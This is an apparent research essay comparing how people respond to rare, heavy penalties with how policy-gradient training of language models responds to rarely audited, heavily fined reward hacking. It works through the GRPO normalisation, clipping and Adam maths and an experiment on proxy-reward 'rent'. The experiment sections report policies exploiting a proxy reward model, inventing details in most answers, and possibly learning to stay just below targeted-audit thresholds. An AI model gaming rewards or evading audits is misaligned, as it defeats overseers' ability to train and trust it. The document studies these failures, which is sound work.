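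When people thought the risk of being caught was low, uncertainty about that risk strengthened its deterrent effect on crimes that bring in money. Loughran and colleagues suggest that police could use this uncertainty to deter more crime with the same number of officers by making patrols unpredictable. The secret cutoff in Ricany may have worked similarly, because drivers who didn't know where enforcement began slowed down more than they needed to.

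Harsher punishment had little visible effect on these young offenders. Those sent to an institution averaged 1.2 new arrests a year, compared with 0.63 for those on probation, but courts had sent the higher-risk offenders to institutions. Among offenders with similar backgrounds, the difference nearly disappeared. Longer stays did not lead to less offending either. Like the speeding-fine results, these findings cover the effect of a punishment on people who have received it, so they don't show whether the threat of a longer one would deter others.

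An arrest may also change beliefs only temporarily. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (2026) analysed the Pathways data and a survey of young people in Denver. People arrested shortly before an interview had raised their estimates considerably, while those arrested earlier in the same period showed a small change that wasn't statistically significant. The article interprets this as a return to earlier beliefs.

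A perfect learner wouldn't forget an arrest just because time had passed, but several undetected crimes after the arrest would lower their estimate of the risk of being caught again. If the fading also occurs in people who commit no further crimes, it suggests that people give the arrest itself less weight over time. Even then, the gradual fading differs from the wavy recency effect, in which people take the most risk soon after a loss. It also differs from the speeding data, where the change in behaviour lasted at least two years.

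People who never offend don't get this evidence. Imagine a woman who thinks that 40% of shoplifters are caught when the true figure is 10%. If she never steals, she will never experience getting away with it, and Lochner's results suggest that she won't learn much from strangers who do, so her overestimate can last for life. An authority that catches few offenders may therefore continue to deter people who have never broken the rule, while those who break it discover how rarely they are caught. The population's average estimate of the risk can stay too high even as the most active offenders lower theirs.

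### Compliance after a tax audit

In a typical tax experiment, participants receive an income each round, decide how much of it to report, and pay a fine if a random audit finds that they reported too little. *Dynamic Behaviour in Tax Evasion* (Mittone, 2006) and *Sequences of Audits, Tax Compliance, and Taxpaying Strategies* (Kastlunger et al., 2009) found that compliance fell immediately after an audit, which seems to contradict learning from punishment. Researchers call this the bomb crater effect, after soldiers who supposedly sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to land in the same place.

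One explanation is that participants misjudge chance in the same way as the soldiers. Suppose that hiding some income saves 6 units, an audit leads to a fine of 100, and every round has a 10% chance of an audit. Hiding the income then loses 4 units on average. Someone who thinks the chance drops to 3% after an audit expects to gain 3 units by hiding it, and stops complying. This would be underweighting, because they act in that round as if the fine were less likely than it is, but it wouldn't result from forgetting the fine or never having seen it.

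The other explanation is that people who have just paid a fine take more risk to win the money back. They may know that the chance is still 10%. This would be a change in their attitude to risk, not underweighting.

Participants who reported honestly and were then audited paid no fine, so they have nothing to win back. If they also comply less in the next round, the better explanation is that people misjudge the chance of another audit, rather than that they are trying to recover a loss.

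Simple reliance on small samples doesn't predict the drop in compliance after an audit. If a participant recalls five past rounds at random, a new audit makes it slightly more likely that the five include an audit, so compliance should rise. The version in which people look for patterns predicts the drop better. After an audit, they recall earlier rounds that also followed one, and there are so few of these that often none was audited.

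After real audits, by contrast, compliance often rises. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven and colleagues, 2011) found that Danish taxpayers reported more income in the year after a randomly assigned audit. Dušek and Traxler cite this study as evidence that past audits may have lasting effects on compliance. But *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (DeBacker and colleagues, 2015) found that US companies became gradually more aggressive in reducing their taxes for a few years after an audit, and then sharply less so.

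The experimental findings don't directly contradict those from real audits, because the conditions differ. A laboratory participant makes the next decision within minutes, while a taxpayer usually waits a year. More importantly, the experimenter keeps the chance of detection fixed, while a real audit can change it. Dušek and Traxler point out that tax authorities may discover hidden sources of income during an audit and may audit the same people more often afterwards. A fine can also make a taxpayer poorer and less willing to take risks.

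Suppose a landlord has been leaving the rent from a flat off their tax return, with a 2% chance of being caught each year, and an audit then reveals the flat. The tax office will almost certainly notice if the landlord leaves out the rent again, so reporting it is now sensible for anyone who understands the odds. The landlord may keep reporting it for as long as the flat has a tenant, without having changed their view of audits in general.

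A lasting response to a real audit is therefore weak evidence about how taxpayers learn from rare penalties. It would be stronger evidence if they also began reporting income that the audit didn't reveal and that the authority is no more likely to check than before. If the landlord also starts to report occasional cash work, the audit has probably changed their belief about the risk. If they add only the rent to their next return, the higher real chance of detection is enough to explain the change.

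Unlike drivers and thieves, taxpayers can also learn that enforcement is lax without ever cheating. Honest taxpayers can be audited, so each year without an audit is evidence that audits are rare. Honest drivers never receive tickets, whether enforcement is strict or lax.

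## Policy-gradient training when few rollouts are audited

Researchers can calculate how much weight policy-gradient training gives to a rare penalty, because the training rule determines how each reward changes the policy's parameters. For a driver or a taxpayer, they have to infer that weight from behaviour. The basic training rule gives a rare penalty the correct weight on average, but several common additions to the rule give it too little.

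### The average update

Most reinforcement learning of language models uses policy gradients. For every rollout, the trainer computes a score vector, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would raise the log-probability of that rollout fastest. (The name comes from statistics and has nothing to do with the reward.) The trainer multiplies each score vector s by the rollout's advantage A and adds up the results for a group of K rollouts:

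update = A₁s₁ + A₂s₂ + … + A_K s_K

Suppose the advantages are centred, so that each is the rollout's reward minus the group's mean, with no further scaling. Li and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and a fixed batch of rollouts, the average update then depends on the audits only through the probability of auditing each violation times the change in its reward. The proof has three steps:

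1. If an audit happens with probability p and changes a violation's reward by d, it changes the average reward by p × d.
2. A centred advantage is a sum of the group's rewards with fixed multipliers: 1 − 1/K for the rollout's own reward and −1/K for each of the others. The average advantage therefore depends only on the average rewards.
3. The score vectors depend on the rollouts and the weights, and the choice of rollouts to audit doesn't affect them. The average update therefore depends only on the average advantages.

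In the earlier group, four violations earn 0.4 each and four honest rollouts earn 0. A 2% chance of a fine of 50 and a 20% chance of a fine of 5 both lower the average reward of a violation from 0.4 to −0.6. The group's average reward becomes −0.3, so each violation has an average advantage of −0.3 and each honest rollout +0.3. The rule of equal deterrence therefore holds exactly for the average advantage, and the rarer fine is not underweighted.

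The audit rate multiplied by the total change an audit makes to the reward has to stay constant. If the trainer also takes back the gain of 0.4, the average change is 0.02 × 50.4 = 1.008 in the 2% regime and 0.2 × 5.4 = 1.08 in the 20% regime. Frequent audits then deter slightly more, for a reason unrelated to how the policy learns.

### Noise and missed groups

A single update can be far from the average. To see how far, take any direction in the space of weights and consider what the fines contribute to the update along it. A rollout contributes nothing unless it is fined, which happens with probability ε. If fined rollouts contribute m on average, with a mean square of q, then all rollouts together contribute εm on average, with a mean square of εq. The signal-to-noise ratio of one rollout is

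ε|m| / √(εq) = √ε × |m| / √q ≤ √ε

because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. This is the bound in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. A fine ten times as large multiplies both m and √q by ten, so the ratio doesn't change.

A rollout is fined only if it contains a violation and is audited. If half of all rollouts contain violations, ε is 1% when 2% of rollouts are audited and 10% when 20% are. The same paper shows that the number of rollouts needed to get even the sign of this contribution right grows in proportion to 1/ε, so the rarer fine needs ten times as many. The problem also gets worse as training succeeds, because fewer violations lead to fewer fines.

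Suppose a training step has 64 groups of eight rollouts, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and each group contains four violations. The 256 violations earn 102 units in total. In the 2% regime they incur an average of about five fines of 50, but 11% of steps contain two fines or fewer. The fines in those steps total less than the violations earn, so the steps push the policy towards violating. In the 20% regime the violations incur an average of about 51 fines of 5, and a step almost never pushes the policy towards violating.

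Most groups in the 2% regime contain no fine, including 85% of those made up entirely of violations. An all-violation group with no fine does no direct harm in this example, because its eight rewards are equal and every advantage is therefore zero. The harmful groups are those with no fine that mix violations with honest rollouts, because they reinforce the violations.

Plyusov and colleagues derive a formula for a parallel problem, in which a group contains both right and wrong answers but misses a rare kind of right answer. Applied to audits, it gives the chance of a harmful group as

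(1 − τ)^K − (μ − τ)^K − (1 − μ)^K

where μ is the share of rollouts that violate and τ the share that violate and get caught. If half the rollouts violate, the result is 92% in the 2% regime and 43% in the 20% regime. It doesn't simply fall as groups grow. In the 2% regime it is 49% for groups of two, which often contain two equal rewards and so produce no update, and 28% for groups of 128, which usually contain a fine.

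The centred update avoids the error that a person relying on small samples would make here. In a mixed group without a fine, the advantages of the four violations sum to +0.8. One fine of 50 changes that sum to −24.2, which cancels the effect of 30 groups without a fine. The policy adds up the effects of all the samples, so a larger fine has a larger effect. Someone who recalls five past violations makes a separate choice from each small sample, so a sample that includes a huge fine prevents only one violation.

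The noise therefore averages out if the trainer uses more rollouts per step, or takes more, smaller steps. It can still do damage before then, for example if one large step in the wrong direction changes much of what the model writes.

### Dividing by the spread of the group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, normally includes group normalisation. Dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps groups with very different spreads of reward on a similar scale, but it also stops any advantage from falling below −(K − 1)/√K.

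To prove this limit, let e be the difference between one rollout's reward and the group's mean, and let σ be the group's standard deviation. The squared differences of all K rollouts then sum to (K − 1)σ².

1. The differences sum to zero, so e is minus the sum of the other K − 1 differences.
2. The square of a sum of K − 1 numbers is at most K − 1 times the sum of their squares (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). So e² ≤ (K − 1) × ((K − 1)σ² − e²).
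3. Collecting the terms in e² gives K × e² ≤ (K − 1)²σ², and therefore |e|/σ ≤ (K − 1)/√K.

The limit is 2.47 for a group of eight, whatever the size of the fine. A very large fine increases the standard deviation almost in proportion to itself, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Li and colleagues also show that, as one penalty grows, the advantage of every other rollout in the group approaches the same positive value, 1/√K, or 0.35 for eight rollouts. Violations that the audit missed also receive this positive advantage.

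The table gives the normalised advantages in the example group of four violations and four honest rollouts.

| | No fine | One fine of 5 | One fine of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught violation | | −2.46 | −2.47 |
| Each uncaught violation | +0.94 | +0.49 | +0.37 |
| Each honest rollout | −0.94 | +0.25 | +0.34 |
| Sum over the four violations | +3.74 | −1.00 | −1.38 |

Normalisation magnifies the small gain from violating in groups without a fine and shrinks the fine in groups that have one. As a result, a group with one fine of 50 cancels only about a third of a group without a fine, rather than 30 such groups.

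The average effect is the effect at each possible number of caught violations, weighted by the probability of that number. The next table shows this average for three combinations with the same expected fine, assuming the trainer audits each violation independently.

| Audits | Average sum over the four violations, centred | Average sum over the four violations, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.8 | +3.74 |
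| 2% chance of a fine of 50 | −1.2 | +3.34 |
| 20% chance of a fine of 5 | −1.2 | +0.75 |
| Certain fine of 1 | −1.2 | −3.74 |

With centred advantages, all three combinations discourage violating equally. With normalised advantages, the certain fine strongly discourages it, but the rare, heavy fine has almost no effect, and even the 20% regime slightly encourages it. In this group, no fine, however large, makes the average push discourage violating unless the audit rate is above about 25%. At an audit rate of 2%, an unlimited fine would still leave the average sum at +3.34.

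A violation that the policy has only begun to try is even harder to discourage. If one rollout in the group violates and the other seven earn 0, the violation's advantage is +2.47 when the trainer misses it and −2.47 when the trainer fines it. If the trainer catches a share p of such violations, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) × 2.47, which is negative only when p is more than half. The sizes of the gain and the fine don't affect this average, as long as the fine is larger than the gain. Li and colleagues give the same condition for a group of two. In practice honest rollouts also differ in reward, which makes the result less extreme.

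Adding more groups to each step doesn't help, because the update is wrong even when averaged over many groups. Larger groups do help, because the standard deviation varies less between groups once each usually contains several fines. If half the rollouts violate, groups of 16 are large enough for the 20% regime to discourage violations on average, while the 2% regime needs groups of about 300.

The trainer could also audit whole groups instead of single rollouts. This changes the average update with normalised advantages but not with centred ones. If the trainer audits all four violations together 20% of the time and none of them otherwise, the average sum is +2.24 instead of +0.75. Larger groups would not help then, since each group would still have either all of its violations fined or none. With a mild penalty, however, auditing whole groups can discourage violations more than auditing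 single rollouts. In an example that Li and colleagues work out for a group of 16, it does so when a caught violation gets a reward of zero, but auditing single rollouts discourages violations more when the reward is −11.5.

### Correcting for the audit rate

When statisticians can check only a fraction p of cases, they normally count each checked case 1/p times, which is called inverse-probability weighting. A trainer who wants the effect of auditing every rollout and changing each violation's reward by d can instead audit a fraction p and change the reward of each caught violation by d/p. The average change per violation is then d for any p. Becker proposed the same exchange of certainty for severity. With centred advantages, this weighting gives the same average update as a full audit.

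Normalisation defeats the correction, because the whole correction is applied to the caught rollout before the group's rewards are divided by their standard deviation. Li and colleagues work through a group of four violations that earn 1.2 each and four failures that earn 0.2 each. A full audit would give each violation −0.8. At an audit rate of 28%, the corrected reward for a caught violation is −5.94. If the trainer catches one of the four, its normalised advantage is −2.42, while each uncaught violation gets +0.59. The violations' advantages, summed, divided by the group size and averaged over all possible audits, come to +0.016. The figure is −0.468 with a full audit and +0.468 with none, so the correction removes nearly all of the push towards violating but does not push the policy away from it. Li and colleagues prove that as the audit rate approaches zero, this average approaches its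 value without any audit, however the trainer changes the rewards of caught violations.

The trainer can avoid this by normalising first and correcting afterwards, a method that Li and colleagues credit to Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman. The trainer selects each group for audit with probability q. In a selected group, the trainer audits all the apparent successes, calculates the normalised advantages with and without the audit, and adds the difference, divided by q, to the unaudited advantages. On average, this gives the same advantages as a full audit.

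However, the correction brings back the noise, so rare audits remain less informative than frequent ones even without the bias. In the example group, fining every violation 1 would change each violation's advantage from +0.94 to −0.94. If the trainer audits 2% of groups, a violation's advantage is −93 when the trainer audits its group and +0.94 otherwise. Its standard deviation is 13, compared with 3.7 with 20% audited. The variance contains the factor (1 − q)/q, just as the variance of a fine contains (1 − p)/p.

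### A rare outcome at its true rate

Forecasting experiments show that normalisation can lead a trained policy to underweight a rare event. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained simple policies to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and rewarded each prediction with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The best prediction under this reward is the true probability. The questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers, and the policies could choose any whole percentage from 1 to 99.

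The policies trained with GRPO predicted 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and 99% for every category above it. When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division by the standard deviation, the predictions matched the true rates. Two other methods that don't divide by it did just as well. The result was similar when they trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the outcomes of experiments on genes. Its predictions were wrong by an average of 29 percentage points with the division and about 4 points without it.

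Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards shrinks updates the most when the less likely outcome occurs, because the rollouts all predict the same event and their rewards spread out more in that case. For example, predictions of 8%, 10% and 12% earn very different rewards if the event happens and almost the same reward if it doesn't.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive how much weight each outcome keeps. In large groups, the update moves the policy towards probabilities proportional to

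true probability of the outcome ÷ standard deviation of the rewards when it occurs

Suppose an event has a true probability of 10% and the predictions are all close to 10%. With the logarithmic reward, the standard deviation of the rewards is about nine times as large when the event happens as when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives the event a relative weight of 0.1/9, compared with 0.9 for its not happening, so the update moves the predictions toward about 1.2%. As the predictions fall, the gap between the two standard deviations grows, which lowers the predictions further.

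The policy in this example has encountered the event at exactly its true rate, and a larger batch would not change the target. This fits the definition of underweighting more clearly than most of the human evidence, where researchers have to rule out small samples and uncertainty about the odds. Such underweighting could also be easy to miss. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, the overconfident policies predicted the more likely outcome about as often as the others did. Ye and colleagues found that normalisation made a forecasting model's probabilities worse but hardly changed how often its top choice was right.

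Forecasting differs from auditing single rollouts because an event affects every member of a group, while an audit affects only one. Ye and colleagues show that, with more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the predictions or shift them in other ways. The experiments confirm that dividing by the spread can distort the weight of a rare event, but they don't measure the effect of a rare fine.

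### Clipping and adaptive optimisers

Even if a trainer keeps advantages centred, the change in the model's weights may not reflect the size of a fine. Li and colleagues note that their result about the average update doesn't extend to the actual change in the weights if the trainer uses gradient clipping or an adaptive optimiser.

Gradient clipping shortens any update whose overall length exceeds a limit. Suppose each step uses one group like the one in the example, and the sum of the violations' advantages measures the update's length. The sum is +0.8 without a fine, −1.7 with one fine of 5 and −24.2 with one fine of 50. With a limit of 1, the sum becomes −1 with either fine. The average is then +0.66 in the 2% regime and −0.26 in the 20% regime, so only the frequent fine discourages violations. In a large batch, clipping changes the balance between gains and fines much less, because nearly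 every step contains several fines and clipping shortens all the updates by similar amounts.

Many trainers also use the form of clipping from proximal policy optimisation (PPO). When the trainer makes several updates from one batch, a rollout stops contributing once its probability has moved far enough in the direction set by its advantage. With a typical limit of 20%, a heavily fined violation could become about 20% less likely, after which making the fine larger would have no further effect until the next batch. Bereket and Leskovec found no systematic bias from this clipping, even with a very tight limit. But they tested it on predictions with moderate rewards, so the results could differ for a penalty a hundred times the usual gain.

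Adam, the most common adaptive optimiser, divides each raw update, or gradient, by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) shows how this can make frequent small gradients outweigh a rare large one. In its example, one gradient in three points in the right direction and has size C, which is more than 2, while the other two point the wrong way and have size 1. The average gradient therefore points in the right direction, and ordinary gradient descent follows it. If the running average has a short enough memory, Adam shrinks the large gradient by a factor of almost C and moves to the worst possible point.

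The setting β₂ determines how many past steps Adam's running average effectively covers. Suppose every training step contains one violation that earns 0.4, and every 50th violation also brings a fine of 50. With β₂ = 0.9, the average covers about ten steps, so a fine has little effect on it by the time the next one arrives. The 49 steps between fines move the policy towards violating by a total of 5.9 units, and the step with the fine moves it back by only 3.2. With β₂ = 0.999, the average covers about a thousand steps. The policy then moves 2.8 units towards violating between fines and 7.0 units back at the fine, so it learns to avoid violating.

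β₂ values this high are normal. Reddi and colleagues describe 0.999 as the usual recommendation, and Li and colleagues used 0.99 and 0.999 in their two training set-ups. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) proves that Adam is safe when β₂ is large enough, but how large depends on the problem. *Divergence Results and Convergence of a Variance Reduced Version of ADAM* (2022) proves that for any batch size there is some problem on which Adam fails, but those problems are specially constructed. In ordinary training, with a high β₂ and several fines in every step, Adam is probably a minor source of bias.

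### When the policy stops sampling the alternative

So far the policy has stayed fixed while the audits varied. In real training, each update changes what the policy samples next, and behaviour it rarely samples can become even rarer.

Plyusov and colleagues study this with a policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions. When the actions in a batch earn positive rewards, the update lowers the raw scores of actions that were not in the batch, even if they are just as good. In a simulation with 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct, the total probability of a correct action rose at every group size. But with groups of intermediate size, most of that probability went to a small subset of the correct actions, and the other correct actions became less likely than at the start.

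The same thing can happen to honest ways of doing a task. If violations earn rewards and mostly escape the audits, training makes them more common and honest rollouts rarer, so later updates have fewer honest rollouts to reinforce. If all eight rollouts in a group are violations and the trainer audits them at the same rate, they have the same average reward, so each has an average advantage of zero. A fine makes the caught violation less likely, but it makes the other seven violations more likely by the same total amount.

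If a policy can only violate or be honest, the average update to its log-odds is proportional to v(1 − v), where v is the probability of violating. At v = 99%, the average update is about 25 times smaller than at 50%, and 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no honest one. The average update still makes violating less likely, but it could take a very long time to have a visible effect.

Early luck therefore matters more when fines are rare. The chance of no fine in the first 100 violations is 13% in the 2% regime and practically zero in the 20% regime. A policy that avoids fines in this period may already be more likely to violate than comply when the first fine arrives. Large batches make such a start unlikely, since a single step with 256 violations has only a 0.6% chance of containing no fine. But they can't correct a policy that already violated almost every time when the audits began.

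### Comparison with people

The table lists each effect next to the human behaviour it most resembles. An effect is a bias if, with the policy held fixed, the average update would still be wrong after any number of repetitions.

| Effect in training | Bias or noise | Do more groups per step help? | Does removing normalisation remove it? | Nearest human behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few fines in a step | Noise | Yes | No | Judging a gamble from a small sample |
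| Groups that contain no fine | Noise, if advantages are centred | Yes | No | Never having met the rare loss |
| Cap on normalised advantages | Bias | No, but larger groups can | Yes | Preferring the option that does better most often |
| Gradient clipping | Bias | Yes | No | Treating a large fine like a small one |
| Adam with a short memory | Bias | Usually | No | Relaxing as a past fine fades |
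| Loss of rarely sampled behaviour | Noise that can become permanent | Partly | No | The hot stove effect |

The cap on normalised advantages is the closest match to how people behave in the gambling experiments. When one rollout in a group violates and the others earn the same reward, the normalised update follows Blavatskyy's rule of preferring whichever option is more likely to win a single round. But the causes differ. People may recall too few outcomes or pay too little attention to their size, whereas the trainer records every reward and then divides out the size of the difference between them. Omitting that division removes the bias in training, but there is no equally simple fix for people.

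The hot stove effect is a looser match, because it leaves people with too little experience of the gamble. A policy that violates too often, by contrast, has plenty of experience of the option with the rare fine but too little of the safe one.

If rare, heavy fines aren't working, a trainer can test whether noise or the cap is responsible by changing the size of the fine and the number of groups separately. Multiplying the fine by ten, with the audit rate still at 2%, changes the average sum for the example group from −1.2 to −19.2 if advantages are centred, but leaves it at +3.34 if they are normalised. Using ten times as many groups per step makes the centred update about three times as precise, but makes the normalised update push in the wrong direction more consistently.

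## A reward-model experiment that holds the expected fine constant

With centred advantages, a 2% chance of a fine of 50 and a 20% chance of a fine of 5 have the same average effect on policy updates, but the rarer fine makes the updates noisier. Wang and colleagues tested whether such fines also work equally well over a full training run. They compared three audit rates with the same expected fine and left out group normalisation, so the cap on normalised advantages could not have weakened the heaviest fines.

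### Two scores for the same answer

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that Wang and colleagues had first trained to answer ordinary requests. The proxy reward came from a reward model built on the same base model, and the gold reward was the average score from two larger reward models with 8 billion parameters each. Both rewards are scaled so that 1 is one standard deviation of the scores for answers written before reinforcement learning began.

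Wang and colleagues call the proxy reward minus the gold reward "rent", after the economists' term for income collected without producing matching value. An answer with a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of 1.2 has a rent of 0.8. Rent stands in for a violation here, though it comes in degrees and needn't involve deliberate cheating. When trained without audits, the policy earned more rent, partly by formatting its answers heavily. It also invented details in 97% of its answers to questions about nonexistent laws, novels and other things, up from 83% before this training.

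### What an audited answer earns

A rollout normally earns its proxy reward. With probability p, the trainer audits it and pays this instead:

R = gold reward − F × max(0, rent − τ)

The tolerance τ is the level of rent that 90% of answers stayed below before reinforcement learning. An audit replaces the proxy reward with the gold reward and fines any rent above τ at a rate of F per unit.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 and the policy writes the answer with a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of 1.2. The answer's rent is then 0.3 above the tolerance. The policy's reward is 2 without an audit, but an audit reduces it to −0.3 in the 20% regime, where F is 5, and to −13.8 in the 2% regime, where F is 50. The expected fine is 0.3 in both regimes, but the average reward is 1.54 in the first and 1.68 in the second, because more frequent audits also replace the proxy reward with the gold reward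 more often.

### Win rates at three audit rates

Each run had 600 steps, with 512 rollouts per step in groups of eight. An answer's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the other seven. Wang and colleagues ran each of the three regimes with three random seeds, keeping p × F = 1 throughout.

Audits feed the gold reward into training, so a policy could learn to exploit the gold reward models as well. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the outcome with two judge models from another family, Gemma 4. The judges compared the policy's answers from before and after reinforcement learning on 300 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. A win rate of 0.5 would mean no improvement.

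| Training condition | Audits in the run | Win rate | Gold reward | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | 0.666 | 1.67 | 0.41 |
| 2% audits, F = 50 | 6,000 | 0.672 | 1.72 | 0.20 |
| 5% audits, F = 20 | 15,000 | 0.709 | 1.71 | 0.21 |
| 20% audits, F = 5 | 61,000 | 0.714 | 1.90 | 0.11 |
| 5% audits, no fine | 15,000 | 0.680 | 1.73 | 0.37 |
| Targeted audits, F = 20 | 25,000 | 0.731 | 1.67 | 0.05 |
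| Gold reward for every rollout | 307,000 | 0.757 | 2.24 | −0.26 |

Across the three regimes, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.065. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat an interval above zero as favouring certainty, and one entirely between −0.03 and 0.03 as fitting Becker's prediction. The slope was almost the same for each judge alone.

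Nearly nine tenths of the rise came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and quadrupling the rate to 20% added only 0.005. The three runs at 5% varied much more than those at the other rates, so it is uncertain where the gains level off. The difference between 2% and 20% is clearer, at about ten times the standard deviation among the runs at either rate.

Training on the gold reward alone shows how much the audits could have achieved. It raised the win rate by 0.091 compared with training without audits. The 2% regime achieved about 7% of that improvement, the 5% regime achieved 47% and the 20% regime achieved 53%.

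Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits. They added a second proxy, built on a Llama model, and audited a rollout whenever the first proxy scored it well above the second. They set the threshold so that 5% of the answers written before reinforcement learning would be audited, but the audit rate rose to 8.2% as the policy changed. The win rate was 0.023 higher than with random 5% audits and the same F. This difference could be due to chance, and the two methods worked about equally well per audit.

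Targeted audits cover every rollout above the threshold and none below it, so the policy can avoid them by staying just below. Wang and colleagues found 3.7% more rollouts there than a smooth distribution would predict, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The interval for the difference just includes zero, so this is only weak evidence that the policy learned to avoid the audits.

### The policy did respond to the rare fine

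The last column of the table measures how much of the policy's apparent progress was rent. The capture index is

1 − (gain in gold reward ÷ gain in proxy reward)

with both gains measured from the start of training. If the proxy reward rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4, so 40% of the gain has no backing in the gold reward. A negative index means that the gold reward rose more than the proxy reward.

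Audits at 2% cut the index from 0.41 to 0.20, slightly below its value with 5% audits. The policy's gold reward was about 0.47 before reinforcement learning, which allows a rough estimate of the amounts behind these ratios. Without audits, the policy gained about 2.0 in proxy reward and 1.2 in gold reward, so its rent rose by 0.8. With 2% audits, it gained about 1.6 in proxy reward and 1.2 in gold reward, and its rent rose by 0.3. Its rent also rose by about 0.3 with 5% audits, and by about 0.2 with 20% audits.

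Even at 2%, the policy faced about ten audits per step. An audit leads to a fine only if the rent is above the tolerance, which was true of about one answer in ten before reinforcement learning. If that share had stayed the same, the run's 6,000 audits would have led to about 600 fines. So the policy's poor win rate can't be explained by it never having sampled the fine, or by a general failure to respond to it.

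The rare fine removed more than half of the added rent, yet the judges hardly preferred the resulting answers to those of the unaudited policy. Both can be true because a policy can stop earning proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't support without learning to write better answers. In another of Wang and colleagues' conditions, each answer earned the lower of two proxy rewards from different model families. The capture index fell to 0.22, about the same as with 2% or 5% audits, but the win rate was 0.614, worse than with no intervention.

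This makes the results harder to compare with the human cheating experiments, in which researchers counted violations. The capture index is closer to such a count than the win rate is, and it shows no advantage for 5% audits over 2% audits. The advantage appears in the win rate, which is based on judges' assessments of answer quality, and the fine affects that quality only indirectly.

### Noise from the heaviest fines

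Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference in win rates to extreme advantages. The lowest advantage was −28.7 in the 2% regime, −7.5 in the 20% regime and −1.3 without audits. They argue that a few fined rollouts therefore dominated each update in the 2% regime.

If one answer in ten exceeds the tolerance, the 2% regime produces about one fine per step, and 36% of steps contain none. The 20% regime produces about ten per step, and almost every step contains several. A fine makes the whole answer less likely, including its good parts. When a step has ten fined answers, the update consistently discourages the features they share, such as excessive formatting, while the effects of their accidental differences partly cancel. When a step has only one, the update discourages that answer's topic and wording as much as the feature that earned the rent.

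This explanation fits a policy that gives up rent without writing better answers. The experiment doesn't test it directly, because the number of fines per step changed with the audit rate. A run with 2% audits and ten times as many rollouts per step would have as many audits per step as the 20% regime. If its win rate rose to about 0.71, noise would be the likely cause of the original difference. Gradient clipping or an adaptive optimiser could also have reduced the effect of the heaviest fines on the policy, and Wang and colleagues did not vary either.

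### More audits also mean more gold reward

A trainer who audits more often replaces more of the proxy reward with gold reward, which could improve the policy even without fines. To check this, Wang and colleagues ran 5% audits with no fine. The win rate was 0.680, which was 0.014 higher than with no audits. Adding the fine of 20 raised it by another 0.029. They conclude that deterrence accounts for most of the effect.

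That conclusion is well supported for the step from 2% to 5%. If the benefit of extra gold reward is proportional to the audit rate, those three percentage points would raise the win rate by about 0.008, far less than the actual increase of 0.037. By the same calculation, the gold reward in the 2% regime adds about 0.006, which is that regime's entire improvement over no audits. The fine of 50 apparently added nothing to the win rate, though it reduced rent.

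The conclusion is much less certain at 20%, because there was no run with 20% audits and no fine. By the same calculation, the gold reward alone would add 0.056, more than the total improvement of 0.048. That estimate is probably too high, because the benefit can't stay proportional to the audit rate all the way to 100%, where the calculation would give three times the actual improvement. But extra gold reward could still explain much of the improvement at 20%.

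The fine also depends on the gold reward, so the two effects are hard to separate. A policy whose answers exceed the tolerance can reduce the fine by writing answers with a higher gold reward or by giving up proxy reward.

### An expected fine at the break-even point

Wang and colleagues chose p × F = 1 after short pilot runs. Of the three values they tried, only this one closed 25% to 75% of the gap in rent between no audits and full gold reward. This choice makes the comparison unusually sensitive to the audit rate.

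Suppose the policy's rent is already above the tolerance, and it finds a way to raise the proxy reward by 1 without changing the gold reward. It gains 1 whenever the trainer doesn't audit, so its average gain is 1 − p. Its expected fine rises by p × F, which equals 1. The average net effect is therefore −p, a loss of 0.02 in the 2% regime and 0.2 in the 20% regime. The net incentive to avoid further rent is ten times as strong with frequent audits, even though the expected fines are equal.

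Below the tolerance there is no fine, and an extra unit of rent gains the policy 0.98 in the 2% regime and 0.8 in the 20% regime. A policy that weighed every outcome correctly would therefore have a stronger incentive to limit its rent in the 20% regime, both above and below the tolerance. The reward formula thus predicts a lower capture index in the 20% regime even without underweighting.

A larger expected fine would make the regimes more comparable. With p × F = 2, an extra unit of rent above the tolerance would lower the policy's average reward by 1.02 with 2% audits and by 1.2 with 20% audits. If rare audits still produced worse answers, the difference in net incentives would be a much weaker explanation.

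### What the experiment settles about underweighting

Equal expected fines did not produce equally good policies, but the experiment gives little reason to think that the policy underweighted the 2% fine. Audits at 2% and 5% reduced the rent about equally. The win rates alone could suggest underweighting, because the win rate with 2% audits was almost the same as with no audits.

The experiment does not show how much of the difference in quality came from noise, from extra gold reward or from the stronger net incentive. All of these audit runs used one policy and one proxy, and the proxy and policy models throughout the study had only 1 to 2 billion parameters. A larger policy would face the same expected rewards, but it might lose less quality from a noisy update or find kinds of rent that this one didn't.

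Higher audit rates also cost more, an expense that Becker's rare, heavy fine was meant to avoid. For every thousand audits, the win rate rose by about 0.001 in the 2% regime, 0.0028 in the 5% regime and 0.0008 in the 20% regime. On these figures, a trainer should avoid the lowest audit rate but has little reason to choose 20% over 5%.

### Other tests with a similar average penalty

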